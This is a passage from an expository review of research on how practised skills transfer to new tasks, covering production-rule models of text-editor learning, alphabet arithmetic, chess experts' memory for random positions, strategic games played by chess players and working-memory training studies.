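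The improvement is real but somewhat less impressive than it looks. When Taatgen built the model, he already knew the results and that the old predictions were all too low. Smaller elements nearly always increase the overlap between two tasks, so almost any switch to smaller elements would have improved the fit. His program also raises predicted transfer by reordering the steps of each new task to match the steps it has already learned as closely as possible. He argues that people probably do the same, and that the procedure stops the modeller from adjusting the order to get a desired result.

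A more basic difficulty is that the simulated beginner starts with no merged units. A student at a secretarial school has been comparing and copying information all her life, and must already have many of the common combinations. If so, she has less to gain from four days of ED than the model does. The programming results raise a similar difficulty. Writing LISP and Prolog surely involves many of the same content-free steps, yet the students' coding hardly benefited. If that is because they had learned those steps long before, the same should be true of people learning text editors. I know of no obvious way for the theory to explain both results without a better account of what beginners already know.

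### Why the size of the unit matters

Suppose that a practised task consists of the steps *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a new task of *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*. If a person has learned the first task as a single unit, *abcd*, the new task doesn't contain that unit, so predicted transfer is zero. If she has learned it as two units, *ab* and *cd*, she can reuse *ab*, and predicted transfer is 50 percent. If she has learned four separate steps, she can reuse three of them, and predicted transfer is 75 percent. The two tasks share three steps in every case, so the prediction depends on how she has grouped the steps.

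How far a skill will transfer can't be predicted from the similarity between tasks alone. Two people may be equally good at the practised task but differ widely on the next one, because one of them learned the practised task in larger pieces. Learning in larger pieces does make performance faster.

The conditions on the "if" side of a rule can also be too specific. The National Academies chapter explains that theories based on production rules attribute many failures of transfer to this, because a person can have a suitable rule without realising that it applies. Training can encourage the problem if every exercise makes it obvious which procedure to use, since learners then get no practice in recognising when to use it.

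General procedures need not be slower. Harvey and Rousseau (1995), in *Development of Text-Editing Skill*, built five text editors, some with specific procedures and some with general ones. The specific procedures were not consistently faster on simple tasks, and the general ones were faster on complex tasks. People also consulted the help facility more often when they used specific procedures, which Harvey and Rousseau took as a sign of forgetting. The evidence is indirect because they varied the design of the commands, not the size of the units in memory.

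In Taatgen's model, the units grow larger with practice. He trained it on ED for one to four blocks of 240 corrections, then switched it to EDT or Emacs with learning turned off. The more it had practised, the smaller the percentage of transfer to either editor. Early practice had produced content-free combinations that the other editors could use, while later practice mostly produced finished rules for ED. Singley and Anderson's count misses this effect because it predicts the same transfer after one day of practice as after a hundred.

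## Does skill become narrower as it becomes automatic?

As Taatgen's model practised more with ED, a smaller share of its skill carried over to other editors. People's skills may narrow in the same way. This could mean that practice widens the gap between their performance on the practised task and on other tasks, even though they improve at all of them. It could also mean that they do worse at the other tasks than they would have with less practice. There is fairly good evidence that the gap widens, but the evidence that more practice makes people worse at other tasks comes mostly from special circumstances.

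The most useful experiments measure transfer at several points during practice, because poor transfer after long practice doesn't by itself show that a skill has narrowed. The skill may have transferred just as poorly after an hour.

### How particulars get into a rule

Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, describes how a beginner, BR, wrote her first LISP function, which had to return the first item of a list. She didn't understand the textbook's template, so she took an example that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius and replaced its parts one by one. This method is slow but works for almost anything. Anderson compares it to using last year's tax forms as a model for this year's.

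His simulation of BR then compiled her steps into new rules. One of them was roughly "if the goal is to write a function of one variable, then write the standard opening with one variable in it, and go on to code what the function calculates". This rule is fast because it no longer refers to the example. Students who wrote the same function with a computer tutor took a median of 237 seconds to type the template for their first function and 96 seconds for their second. But the rule's condition now includes "one variable", so it doesn't apply when the student needs a function of two variables, and she has to go back to the example.

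More practice merges rules into larger ones, which apply less often. Taatgen's *Diminishing Return in Transfer* describes a model that Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built of a task with ten lights, one for each finger. Some of the lights come on, and the person presses with the matching fingers. There are 1,023 possible patterns. The model starts with a rule for each light and gradually combines them. A rule for a particular state of two lights is useful on one trial in four, because each light can be on or off. A rule for five lights is useful on one trial in 32. A rule for a whole pattern saves the most time when it applies, but it is useful on only one trial in 1,023.

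### Answers recalled from memory

Someone who repeatedly meets the same questions may start to remember the answers instead of working them out. Logan and Klapp (1991) studied this in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, using a kind of sum that isn't taught at school. People judged whether equations were true, such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. Each person practised 40 problems, made from ten letters and the digits 2 to 5, over 12 sessions. Each session had nearly 500 trials, so every problem appeared about 12 times.

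In the first session, each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the response, which suggests that people were counting. By the twelfth session, a step added only 45 milliseconds, less time than people need to recite a letter. When they switched to ten new letters, the time per step rose nearly to where it had started, even though the task and instructions were the same and they had done the task well over 5,000 times. The National Academies chapter attributes the small amount of transfer to faster counting.

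This narrowness does not require long practice. In another experiment, Logan and Klapp had people memorise six of these facts by rote, and the facts became equally automatic in a single session. How fast people learned depended on how often each fact came up, not on how many facts there were.

Later work suggests that people switched to memory less completely than it seemed. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Do production and verification tasks in arithmetic rely on the same cognitive mechanisms?*, argue that the time per step had fallen so much mainly because people memorised the problems with the largest digit. They trained 17 adults for 12 sessions to produce the answers themselves, and average solution times fell from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds. At the end, problems with larger digits still generally took longer, except those with the largest digit, so people may have been counting faster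 rather than remembering.

In *Individual Differences in the Evolution of Counting*, Dewi and Thevenot (2022) then compared how well different people's skill transferred to new problems. After 12 sessions, some people still took steadily longer as the digit got larger, and their skill transferred in the first session with new problems. Others had become unusually fast on the problems with the largest digit, a sign that they remembered those answers. In this group, transfer appeared only after two sessions with new problems. Both groups had practised equally long, so the difference seems to come from how they produced their answers. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to a method, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

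Practice probably matters because it changes how people solve the problems. People who have seen each alphabet problem only six times are still mostly counting, and at that stage practising B + 5 also makes them faster at B + 3. Chen and a colleague at the University of Saskatchewan made the same comparison with ordinary sums, which adults have known since childhood. In three experiments with 108 people, practising 4 + 3 didn't make them faster at 4 + 2 or 4 + 1. They did get faster when the same sum came up again, so they could still improve on such easy sums.

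### Reading code and writing it

Practice can also make knowledge usable in only one direction. In LISP, the function LIST combines its inputs into a list, so applying it to A and B produces (A B). In Anderson's theory, a person who reads code compiles this fact into a rule such as "if the goal is to evaluate LIST with two items, put their values in a list", while a person who writes code compiles it into "if the goal is to produce (A B), use LIST". Neither rule can be used for the other task, even though both come from the same fact.

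McKendree and Anderson tested this with students who spent four days working out what LISP expressions produce. Their average time per problem fell from 18.2 seconds to 10.0, and their accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent. The students also wrote a few expressions on the first and fourth days, and their accuracy at writing them rose only from 71 to 74 percent.

The students' reading skill was quite specific. They needed 6.6 seconds for combinations of functions that had come up often and 8.6 seconds for rarer combinations, although they had practised the individual functions equally often. The data inside the expressions changed every time, so the students could not have been remembering answers. They seem to have learned rules for particular combinations.

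The experiment doesn't quite support Anderson's conclusion that people get "no transfer at all" when they use the same knowledge in a different way. The students took their first writing test at the end of the first day, after hours of reading practice, so the 71 percent already included any early benefit to their writing. The figures show only that three more days of reading practice improved their writing very little. Perhaps the first day helped with both skills and later days with only one, which would mean the skill narrowed, but showing this would require a writing test before the practice began.

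*Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills* (Pennington, 1995) suggests that practice at reading code helps people write it, and vice versa. Pennington and her colleagues built a simulation to predict the transfer between evaluating LISP instructions and writing them, then trained people on one task or the other. People showed substantially more transfer than the simulation predicted. A further study suggested that the extra transfer came from facts about LISP that people had elaborated as they practised. Pennington concludes that research on skill overestimates how closely knowledge is tied to one use.

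The disagreement is about how much transfers, since Pennington's learners were still better in the direction they had practised. The National Academies chapter mentions a similar case outside programming, in which trainees learned to recognise correct flight paths but became no better at producing them.

### Transfer measured as practice continues

In 1994, Anderson and Jon Fincham designed a task that can show how a preference for using a rule in one direction develops. People memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and on Monday at 4 p.m. Each fact was an example of a rule. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier than the first. People then saw one of the two times for a sport and worked out the other, always in the same direction for a given rule, such as from the first time to the second. After 40 or more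 trials, they were faster and more accurate in that direction than in reverse.

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, extended the practice to four or five days and introduced the reverse direction for two more rules each day, so some rules had much more one-way practice than others before people first had to reverse them. In the first two of their three experiments, rules with more one-way practice showed a larger difference in speed between the two directions on the day they were first reversed, which is direct evidence of narrowing. In their account, people begin by recalling the rule as a fact, which they can use equally well in either direction, and later compile production rules that work only in the practised direction.

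The effect was small, though. On the last day of the second experiment, people were 0.60 seconds faster in the practised direction for the rules they had started reversing most recently, and responses in that experiment averaged about eight seconds. People also became faster overall at newly reversed rules from one day to the next, so more one-way practice had not made them worse in the other direction. Part of this improvement must have come from getting used to the task and from reversing other rules.

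Peter Frensch found a similar pattern in 1991, in an experiment that Taatgen describes. People solved six equations by filling in numbers. One group always worked from top to bottom, another worked in random order, and a third solved each equation several times before moving to the next. All three groups then solved the equations from top to bottom, with one equation changed. When training had lasted 25 trials, the groups did equally well on the changed set. When it had lasted 75 trials, the group that had always worked from top to bottom did best and the group that had repeated single equations did worst, and the difference lasted to the end of the experiment.

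In Taatgen's model of this experiment, people first learn to solve the equations, which helps in any order. They are slower to learn to move through a particular sequence, which helps only with that sequence. Longer training therefore made the groups less alike by giving one group an extra skill that fitted the test, without taking away anything the other groups had already learned.

In his longer 2013 paper, Taatgen still says there is limited evidence that transfer declines with expertise. One of his examples is a 1993 study by Frensch and David Geary, in which extra practice on simple addition did little to improve multicolumn addition. Frensch and Geary thought their subjects were already so good at simple addition that more practice had little general benefit. This would explain the result even if practice didn't change how people did the sums.

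### When expertise gets in the way

In the cases so far, expertise failed to help in a new situation. It would do harm if experts handled the new situation worse than people with less practice. In 1989 Frensch and Robert Sternberg looked for this by having expert and novice bridge players play with altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change had the player with the lowest card in one round lead the next, instead of the winner. This change disrupted the experts' play more than the novices'.

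An expert plans several rounds ahead and relies on knowing who will lead, while a novice hardly plans and so has less to lose. But the experts' bigger drop doesn't mean they ended up playing worse than the novices, because a player who falls from excellent to good is still better than one who stays mediocre.

Chess experts can miss the best solution because they already know a good one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave players positions with two ways to win. One was the smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was shorter but less familiar. According to Bilalić and McLeod (2014), all the players in one test insisted, after an average of 37 seconds, that the smothered mate was the fastest win. They then saw a board on which only the shorter solution worked, and found it easily. When they learned that it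 had also been available on the first board, one player said that was impossible.

Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Eye movements suggest how it works. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) found that a player's first idea draws attention to the parts of the board that fit it and away from the rest, even when the player believes they are looking for alternatives.

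Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, estimate that the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. However, it held better players back less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise simply made people rigid. Experts also avoid a familiar move when it is a blunder, so the effect seems to require a move that is good enough to look like the answer.

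This failure differs from the one in alphabet arithmetic. The chess players were able to find the shorter win, as the second board showed, but they never looked for it because the familiar pattern came to mind first. Anderson analyses the effect as perfect transfer, in which old rules work as well as ever but produce a poor solution, so on this account the players' old skill transfers too readily.

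Anderson's theory also implies that old rules should not slow down new ones. He and Singley tested this by rearranging the keys of Emacs so that, for example, the command for deleting a letter moved the cursor down a line. People who switched to this version after two days of normal Emacs were slower for a day than people who had not switched, but much faster than they had been as beginners. When they returned to normal Emacs two days later, they were as fast as the people who had used it throughout, because the two versions rely on largely the same rules. The conflicting keys did little harm, but two days is very little practice compared with a bridge expert's years.

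### When practice narrows a skill

These studies suggest that a skill narrows most when practice repeats the same items or always uses the knowledge in the same direction. The length of practice seems to matter less. Six memorised facts can become automatic in one session and be of no use for learning a seventh fact, while people who keep counting for 12 sessions can still apply their skill to new letters.

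MacKay's bilingual speakers, described earlier, repeated a sentence only 12 times, which is far too few to make it automatic in the way that changing gear is automatic for a driver. Their pronunciation of English and German was automatic, because they had practised it for years. So although their practice of a sentence carried over fully to its translation, this isn't a clear exception to the pattern that skill narrows as it becomes automatic.

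That left only the meaning of the new sentence to practise, which the two versions shared. Reder and Klatzky (1994), in *The Effect of Context on Training*, give writing one's own name as the opposite case. More practice with the usual hand should do almost nothing for the other hand, because the two tasks share only the name, which can't become any more familiar. Transfer depends on whether there is still something to learn in the parts that two tasks share. If there is, automatic skill in the other parts can make transfer easier.

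Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed in 1986 that expertise can develop in two ways. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones when conditions change. Hatano had studied abacus masters who could repeat long strings of digits but were no better than other people at remembering letters or the names of fruit. By contrast, Inagaki found that young children who had kept goldfish were better at predicting how a frog would behave, although they had never kept frogs. Families choose whether to keep fish, so those children may have differed in other ways.

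The distinction is useful because it separates fluency from understanding, which many studies of practice treat as the same thing. It is less useful for prediction, because if researchers call an expert adaptive for coping with a new problem, they can't also use the label to explain why she coped. Hatano and Inagaki did suggest some conditions that favour adaptive expertise, including varied tasks and freedom from pressure to perform quickly.

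Experiments on varied practice give this some support. In *Practice Schedules and the Use of Component Skills in Problem Solving*, Carlson and Yaure (1990) had people practise calculations with several logical functions, either in mixed order or one function at a time. Mixed practice usually slows learning, but the people who had practised in mixed order were better at later problems that required switching between the functions. In Frensch's experiment, by contrast, the people who had always practised in one order did best, because the test used that same order. Mixed practice seems to help when the new task also requires people to choose what to do next.

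Reder and Klatzky recommend that trainers vary the context and combine concrete examples with abstract rules. They also argue that successful transfer is more common than the literature suggests, because people notice transfer only when it fails. A computer user who moves from typed commands to menus, for example, usually adapts without trouble, and nobody thinks this needs explaining. But the National Academies chapter reports little evidence that people who had practised on varied problems could generalise to very different ones. They apparently had to notice what the problems had in common, or have someone point it out.

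## Do chess experts lose their advantage on random positions?

The best-known evidence that expertise is narrow comes from chess. Strong players who look at a position from a real game for a few seconds can remember most of it. If the pieces stand on random squares, they remember only slightly more than beginners do. For decades, textbooks wrongly said they remember no more.

### Five seconds with a chessboard

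The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the original experiment in 1946, and Gobet (1998) describes it in *Expert Memory*. De Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then removed it and asked them to rebuild it on another board. The grandmaster put an average of 93 percent of the pieces on the right squares after seeing them for 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player tested, a strong club player, placed barely half correctly.

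De Groot had also asked 22 players, six of them grandmasters, to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, the grandmasters considered about as many moves as the weaker players. Stronger and weaker players therefore differed much more on the memory test than in how many moves they considered.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, an intermediate player and a novice, who saw each position for five seconds. The master was far ahead on positions from games, but on random boards he put back only about two pieces correctly and the novice about three. This suggested that the master knew a lot of chess but did not have a better memory in general. But with one player at each level, a difference of one piece could easily be chance.

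Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembers pieces in groups, which they called chunks. Players put back several pieces in quick succession, then paused before the next group. Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two chunks, and found that the master's chunks were larger and more numerous than those of weaker players. A typical chunk is a castled king with the pawns in front of it, or a chain of pawns that protect each other. On their theory, short-term memory holds about seven chunks, whatever their size. A player who sees groups of four pieces rather than single pieces can therefore remember about 28 pieces instead of seven, and most positions contain fewer than 28.

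The theory also explains why psychologists prefer to show positions so briefly. It takes about eight seconds to learn a new chunk, so a player who sees the board for only five seconds must rely on patterns learned earlier. Estimates of how many patterns a grandmaster knows range from 10,000 to 100,000, which is comparable to the number of words a competent English speaker knows. Chase and Simon thought it would take at least ten years to learn that many patterns.

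Pauses are an indirect way to find chunks, since a slow player may pause in the middle of one. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) used a method that needs no timing. They had people see and rebuild the same board several times, and counted a group of pieces as a chunk if someone placed them together on both the first and second attempts. They tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. On game positions, the two groups differed in almost every feature of their chunks, and stronger players tended to have larger chunks.

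### The advantage that survives

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found 13 experiments in which players of different strengths rebuilt random boards after seeing them for at most ten seconds. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own study. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand times.

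The mistake probably lasted so long because most of these experiments found no statistically significant difference. Each had between 3 and 40 players, and a small effect often fails to reach significance in groups of that size. Psychologists treated each result on its own as evidence of no effect, although nearly all the differences were in the same direction.

Chess experts keep some of their advantage on random positions, but it is much smaller than on real ones. Players rated 400 Elo points higher, enough to win about nine games in ten, remembered roughly one more piece on random positions and five more on positions from real games. In the 12 experiments where the strongest group came out ahead on random positions, its lead ranged from half a piece to five pieces.

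In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters misplaced an average of 1.0 piece on random boards they had seen for five seconds, while the weakest group misplaced 3.4. The difference was not significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger players just guessed more often, since more guesses should put more pieces on the wrong squares.

The psychologists Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang raised a better objection in 1998. Experimenters usually made a random board by shuffling the pieces of a real position, so it still had one king on each side and a normal number of pawns. Masters know what is usually left on the board after 20 moves and could use that knowledge to fill gaps in their memory. Vicente and Wang predicted that the masters' advantage would disappear if the choice of pieces was random too.

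Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, tested this prediction on 36 players. Some boards had randomly chosen pieces on random squares. One, for example, had three black knights and three white bishops. The table gives the percentage of pieces that each group replaced correctly after seeing a board for five seconds. The boards had 25 pieces on average.

| Players | Game position (%) | Shuffled pieces (%) | Random pieces on random squares (%) |
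|---|---|---|---|
| 7 grandmasters | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| 12 masters and experts | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| 10 moderate to strong club players | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| 7 weak club players | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

The grandmasters' lead over the weakest group falls from about 11 pieces on game positions to 1.5 on shuffled ones, and to less than one on fully random boards. The last figure probably understates the effect of skill, because the stronger players were older and recall declined with age. After adjusting for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimate that a grandmaster would recall about 1.25 more pieces than an average club player on fully random boards. This counts against Vicente and Wang's prediction, though not overwhelmingly, since the effect is small and the grandmasters did slightly worse than the group below them.

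Better players did not score higher on a separate test of visual memory, and they reported somewhat less interest in the random boards than weaker players did. So neither better visual memory nor greater effort seems to explain the result.

In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked for the same effect in other fields, including music, sport and programming. Programmers, for example, tried to remember programs whose lines had been scrambled. Experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material averaged r = .41 across the 28 samples (903 people) for which Sala and Gobet could calculate it.

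This correlation is probably too high, because small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature. A standard correction that estimates the missing results reduces it to .29. Expertise would then account for about 8 percent of the differences in recall between people, instead of 17 percent.

The correlation was .69 for music, .42 for games, .36 for programming and .30 for sport, though with only three samples the sport result was not statistically significant. The correlation for music may be high because some experiments showed people five notes, each in one of nine positions on the stave, and a random sequence of that kind isn't very different from a real tune. Some programmers had up to ten minutes with the scrambled lines, which is long enough to learn new patterns or work out what the program does, so their advantage may not have come only from recognising familiar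 pieces of code.

At least one textbook now includes the correction. Macmillan's *Chess memory*, an illustration for students, plots the results of the 13 chess experiments for both game and random boards.

### Why a small advantage is what chunks predict

A shuffled board still contains some familiar patterns by chance. If it has six white pawns, the probability that two particular squares both hold one is 6/64 × 5/63, or about 1 in 134. For three particular squares it is about 1 in 2,100, and for four about 1 in 42,000. A player who knows 40 two-pawn patterns will find an average of 0.3 of them on each board, and a player who knows 200 will find an average of 1.5. The larger patterns that help a master so much in real games will almost never appear.

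If expertise consists partly of a large store of chunks, experts should keep a small advantage on random boards. Gobet and Waters checked the size of this advantage with CHREST, a computer model that learns patterns by scanning positions from master games. They chose versions of the model, with about 1,000 to 300,000 chunks, that matched each group of players on recall of game positions, then tested those versions on random boards. On fully random boards, the model predicted that recall would rise by 6.1 percentage points for every 100 points on the British rating scale, and the players' recall rose by 5.2 percentage points.

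The model's predictions were much less accurate when only a third of the pieces were random. It predicted that grandmasters would put back 53 percent of the pieces, but they put back only 28 percent. Some players said that when a board did not look like a game, they concentrated on a small part of it. When Gobet and Waters limited the model to two rows, its results came closer to the players'. This strategy may explain the gap, but Gobet and Waters had not recorded which strategy each player used.

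Other theories attribute the expert's memory to high-level understanding. Dennis Holding argued that masters remember the gist of a position, such as which opening it came from and which side is attacking. A random position didn't come from an opening and has no plan behind it, so it has no gist to remember. Gobet and Simon point out that such theories can explain the advantage masters keep on random positions only with an extra assumption, for example that masters are more familiar with chess material in general.

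Masters are better than novices at saying whether a square such as e4 is white or black, which suggests that they know the board itself better. They may also notice that two pieces stand a knight's move apart, even if those pieces never stand there in real games. Gobet and Simon accept that this knowledge may contribute to masters' advantage on random positions. The results on random boards are therefore good evidence that gist can't be the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that remembered groups of pieces account for all of the remaining advantage.

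High-level knowledge may still matter on ordinary positions. In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, Lane and Chang gave 79 players a memory test and a test of facts about chess. The two scores correlated at .67, and knowledge still explained 16 percent of the differences in memory after Lane and Chang allowed for how much people had played and studied. They conclude that both concepts and familiar patterns are important. But people who learn more from the same hours of study may pick up both more facts and more patterns, so allowing for hours doesn't completely separate the two.

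Chase and Simon's original theory also had to be revised. If players held a position only in short-term memory, another task should have erased it. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the board, sometimes with a distracting task in between, and their recall fell by only 6 to 8 percent. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that experts develop some of their chunks into templates. A template has a fixed core of pieces and open slots, which the player can quickly fill with details that vary from game to game. A typical template holds about ten pieces.

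As with the text editors, how widely the skill applies depends on the size of its units. A pair of pawns can appear on almost any board, but a template fits only one type of position. If masters rely on templates, that would explain why they do so well on game positions and why they lose most of that advantage when the pieces are shuffled. It would also mean that they do worse on normal positions of a type they rarely play.

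### From memory to moves

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested chess experts of similar general strength who specialised in different openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game. The experts recalled positions and solved problems from their own openings and from others. In their own openings, they did about as well on both tasks as players one standard deviation stronger, which is roughly the difference between a master and a grandmaster.

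The players also considered fewer options and looked further ahead on problems from their own openings than on other problems. The rules and pieces are the same in every opening, so knowledge of particular kinds of position was presumably what didn't carry over. The loss was still limited, because a grandmaster who plays like a master in an unfamiliar opening will beat nearly everyone.

The evidence from Bilalić and his colleagues suggests that experts depend more on familiarity than on general problem-solving strategies. They infer that the search for general strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed, but their evidence is not enough to support this, because they did not try to teach anyone a strategy.

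This experiment is valuable because it measured problem solving as well as recall. Chess players can see the board during a normal game, so they don't need to remember it. Recall is useful to psychologists only as an indication of what players know, and knowing a pattern doesn't guarantee a good move. An extension of CHREST that chooses moves purely by recognising patterns plays weak chess, according to Gobet and Waters. The players who insisted on the smothered mate, described earlier, recognised a pattern correctly and missed a shorter win because of it.

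Holding argued that masters play better mainly because they search and evaluate better. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replies that his theory lacks some necessary mechanisms, which pattern recognition could supply. The two views can be combined, because a player who immediately recognises two promising moves still has to calculate where each one leads, but has more time to do it.

Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports on an experiment in which Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues gave the recall test to 51 beginners, all university students with 6 to 24 months of basic training. Each student saw 40 boards for five seconds each, half from games between highly ranked players and half random. The students replaced more pieces on the game boards than on the random ones, so people seem to start learning chunks early.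 Recall of game positions was the best predictor of the students' estimated ratings, explaining 35 percent of the differences between them. Tests of planning and mental flexibility did not predict the ratings.

The ratings came from ten chess puzzles, so the study connects recall with the ability to find good moves. It doesn't establish that better recall causes better moves, because students who practise more may improve at both. Petrova mentions training beginners on common positions. An experiment could test this idea by assigning some beginners to such training.

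Recall scores on random boards, where a master remembers four pieces and a beginner three, also don't show that a master's decisions become almost as bad as a beginner's. In the recall test, players see the board for only a few seconds and then have to rely on memory. A master who could study a random position for ten minutes would still know how every piece moves and could still calculate. People may well choose worse moves on such boards, as *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) acknowledges, but that study has no human results for its positions, so it doesn't measure how much worse their moves would be.

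### Away from the board

Random boards still use chess pieces. Outside chess, experts' memory seems to be ordinary. Gobet and Simon cite a 1927 study in which top masters did better than other people on memory tests with chess material but not on unrelated tests.

Bühren and Frank (2009) studied reasoning in a much larger experiment, reported in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*. They invited readers of a chess news site to choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average choice would win. Economists call this game a beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

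The game rewards thinking about what others will think. If everyone chose at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone else also reasons that far, the best guess is 22, and each further step lowers it again. The only number that everyone could choose without anyone wanting to change is 0. But people usually stop after a step or two, which makes 0 a poor guess.

The chess players' average guess was 32.2, so the winning number was 21.5. This was within the normal range, since earlier experiments had produced winning numbers of about 24 in a laboratory and on the internet, and between 12 and 15 in newspapers and magazines, whose readers had more time to think. The 28 grandmasters guessed 33.0 on average, slightly higher than everyone else. Bühren and Frank's preliminary estimate was that 333 extra Elo points brought a player only one unit closer to the winning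 number. One of the three winners had prepared by asking several groups of people the question, including mathematics classes.

A second round tested whether the grandmasters had seen that 0 was the theoretical solution but expected little of their opponents. People played only against others of similar strength, and they knew the winning number from the first round. Even then, the stronger players lowered their guesses less than the weaker ones did. *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares* (2012), the published version of the study, concludes that grandmasters act much like other people even against players of about their own strength.

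Comparing the study's stronger and weaker chess players is more informative than comparing its results with those of earlier experiments, which recruited different people in different ways. But the participants were volunteers playing for small prizes, and some may not have thought hard. The study also can't show how learning chess affects people, because it didn't assign anyone to learn the game, as some experiments on chess lessons do with children.

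Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij got the opposite result when they had chess players play the centipede game, in which two people take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money or pass and let it grow. If both expect the other to take the money at the next opportunity, the first player should take it at once. Ordinary people usually pass, but Bühren and Frank report that all the grandmasters in this experiment chose this theoretical solution.

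The centipede game may suit chess players because solving it requires working backwards from the end of a sequence of moves, which they often do, while the beauty contest requires guessing what thousands of strangers will choose. This explanation would fit the theory of identical elements, but it was made after the results were known. Taking the money at once also depends on what a player expects the opponent to do, so the result may reflect grandmasters' beliefs about each other more than their skill at reasoning. A better test would use two unfamiliar games, only one of which requires working backwards. Researchers would predict beforehand that stronger chess players would do better at that one.

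## Does training general mental abilities work?

Experimenters can test what practice itself does to the mind by assigning some people to practise one thing and then testing everyone on another. In the past two decades psychologists have run hundreds of such experiments on cognitive training, demanding exercises intended to improve general abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning. Cognitive training applies the old idea of formal discipline, using computer games instead of Latin.

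### The n-back experiments

Much of this research concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, as in mental arithmetic. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that training working memory raised people's scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In a typical question, the test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and picks the pattern that completes it.

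Their exercise, the dual n-back, shows a square in changing positions while a voice reads out letters. The person judges whether the current position or letter matches the one n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the second K is a match. The program raises n as the person improves. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8 to 19 days, and that the training explained 7 percent of the variance in intelligence scores afterwards. Those who trained for more days seemed to gain more.

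The idea was plausible because people with better working memory also tend to reason better. The two abilities share about half their variance. But Redick, Shipstead and colleagues point out in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that the other half is not shared, so working memory could improve a lot without any effect on reasoning.

They also found problems in the 2008 report. It pooled four small experiments, some with only seven or eight people in a group. People who trained for 8 sessions took one intelligence test, while the others took a different one. The time limit for the second test was 10 minutes in two experiments and 20 in the third. The gains were not significant after 8 or 12 sessions. The apparent benefit of longer training may therefore be partly due to the change of test.

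In 2010 Jaeggi's group ran a larger experiment in which everyone took both tests. On one, people who had practised the dual n-back gained 0.98 standard deviations, against 0.10 for the control group. On the other, they gained 0.49 against 0.29, which was not a significant difference. Both tests use grids of patterns, so a real improvement in reasoning should have shown up on both.

### What the control group does

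In the 2008 and 2010 comparisons, the control group took the tests twice and did nothing in between. The trained group had practiced day after day and probably expected the exercise to help, so they may have tried harder on the second test. An active control group helps rule this out. Its members do another demanding exercise that they could equally expect to help, but that doesn't train the ability in question.

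Redick and his colleagues gave one group 20 sessions of the dual n-back and a second group 20 sessions of visual search. Both exercises became harder as people improved. They chose visual search because earlier studies of more than 500 people had found no relation between working memory capacity and skill at it. A third group did no training. Everyone took 17 tests before, halfway through and after the training period, including several tests of each main ability, so that a quirk of one test would not decide the result. Both trained groups got better at their own exercise, but the n-back group showed no positive transfer to any of the tests.

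*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes a second attempt to replicate the effect, with an attention-tracking exercise for the active control group. People kept their gains on the trained tasks for at least six months, again without any transfer. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people on a different kind of memory task. Their subjects improved on similar tasks with new materials, but not on tests of fluid intelligence.

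The largest early trial was Adrian Owen's in 2010, in which 11,430 people trained online for six weeks in reasoning, memory, planning and attention. According to *Evaluating Weaknesses of "Perceptual-Cognitive Training" and "Brain Training" Methods in Sport*, they improved on the tasks they had practised but not on others, even closely related ones. *Online games training aging brains* objects that many of Owen's participants did not keep to the programme. Its own study found that training games modestly improved inductive reasoning, but had no benefit on measures of task switching, memory span or divided attention.

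Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, analysed data from 60,222 people and found no advantage in memory, reasoning or verbal ability among those who said they did brain training. Despite its size, the study is weaker evidence than a trial, because people who worry about their memory may be more likely to buy such programs, which could hide a real benefit.

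### Combining the results

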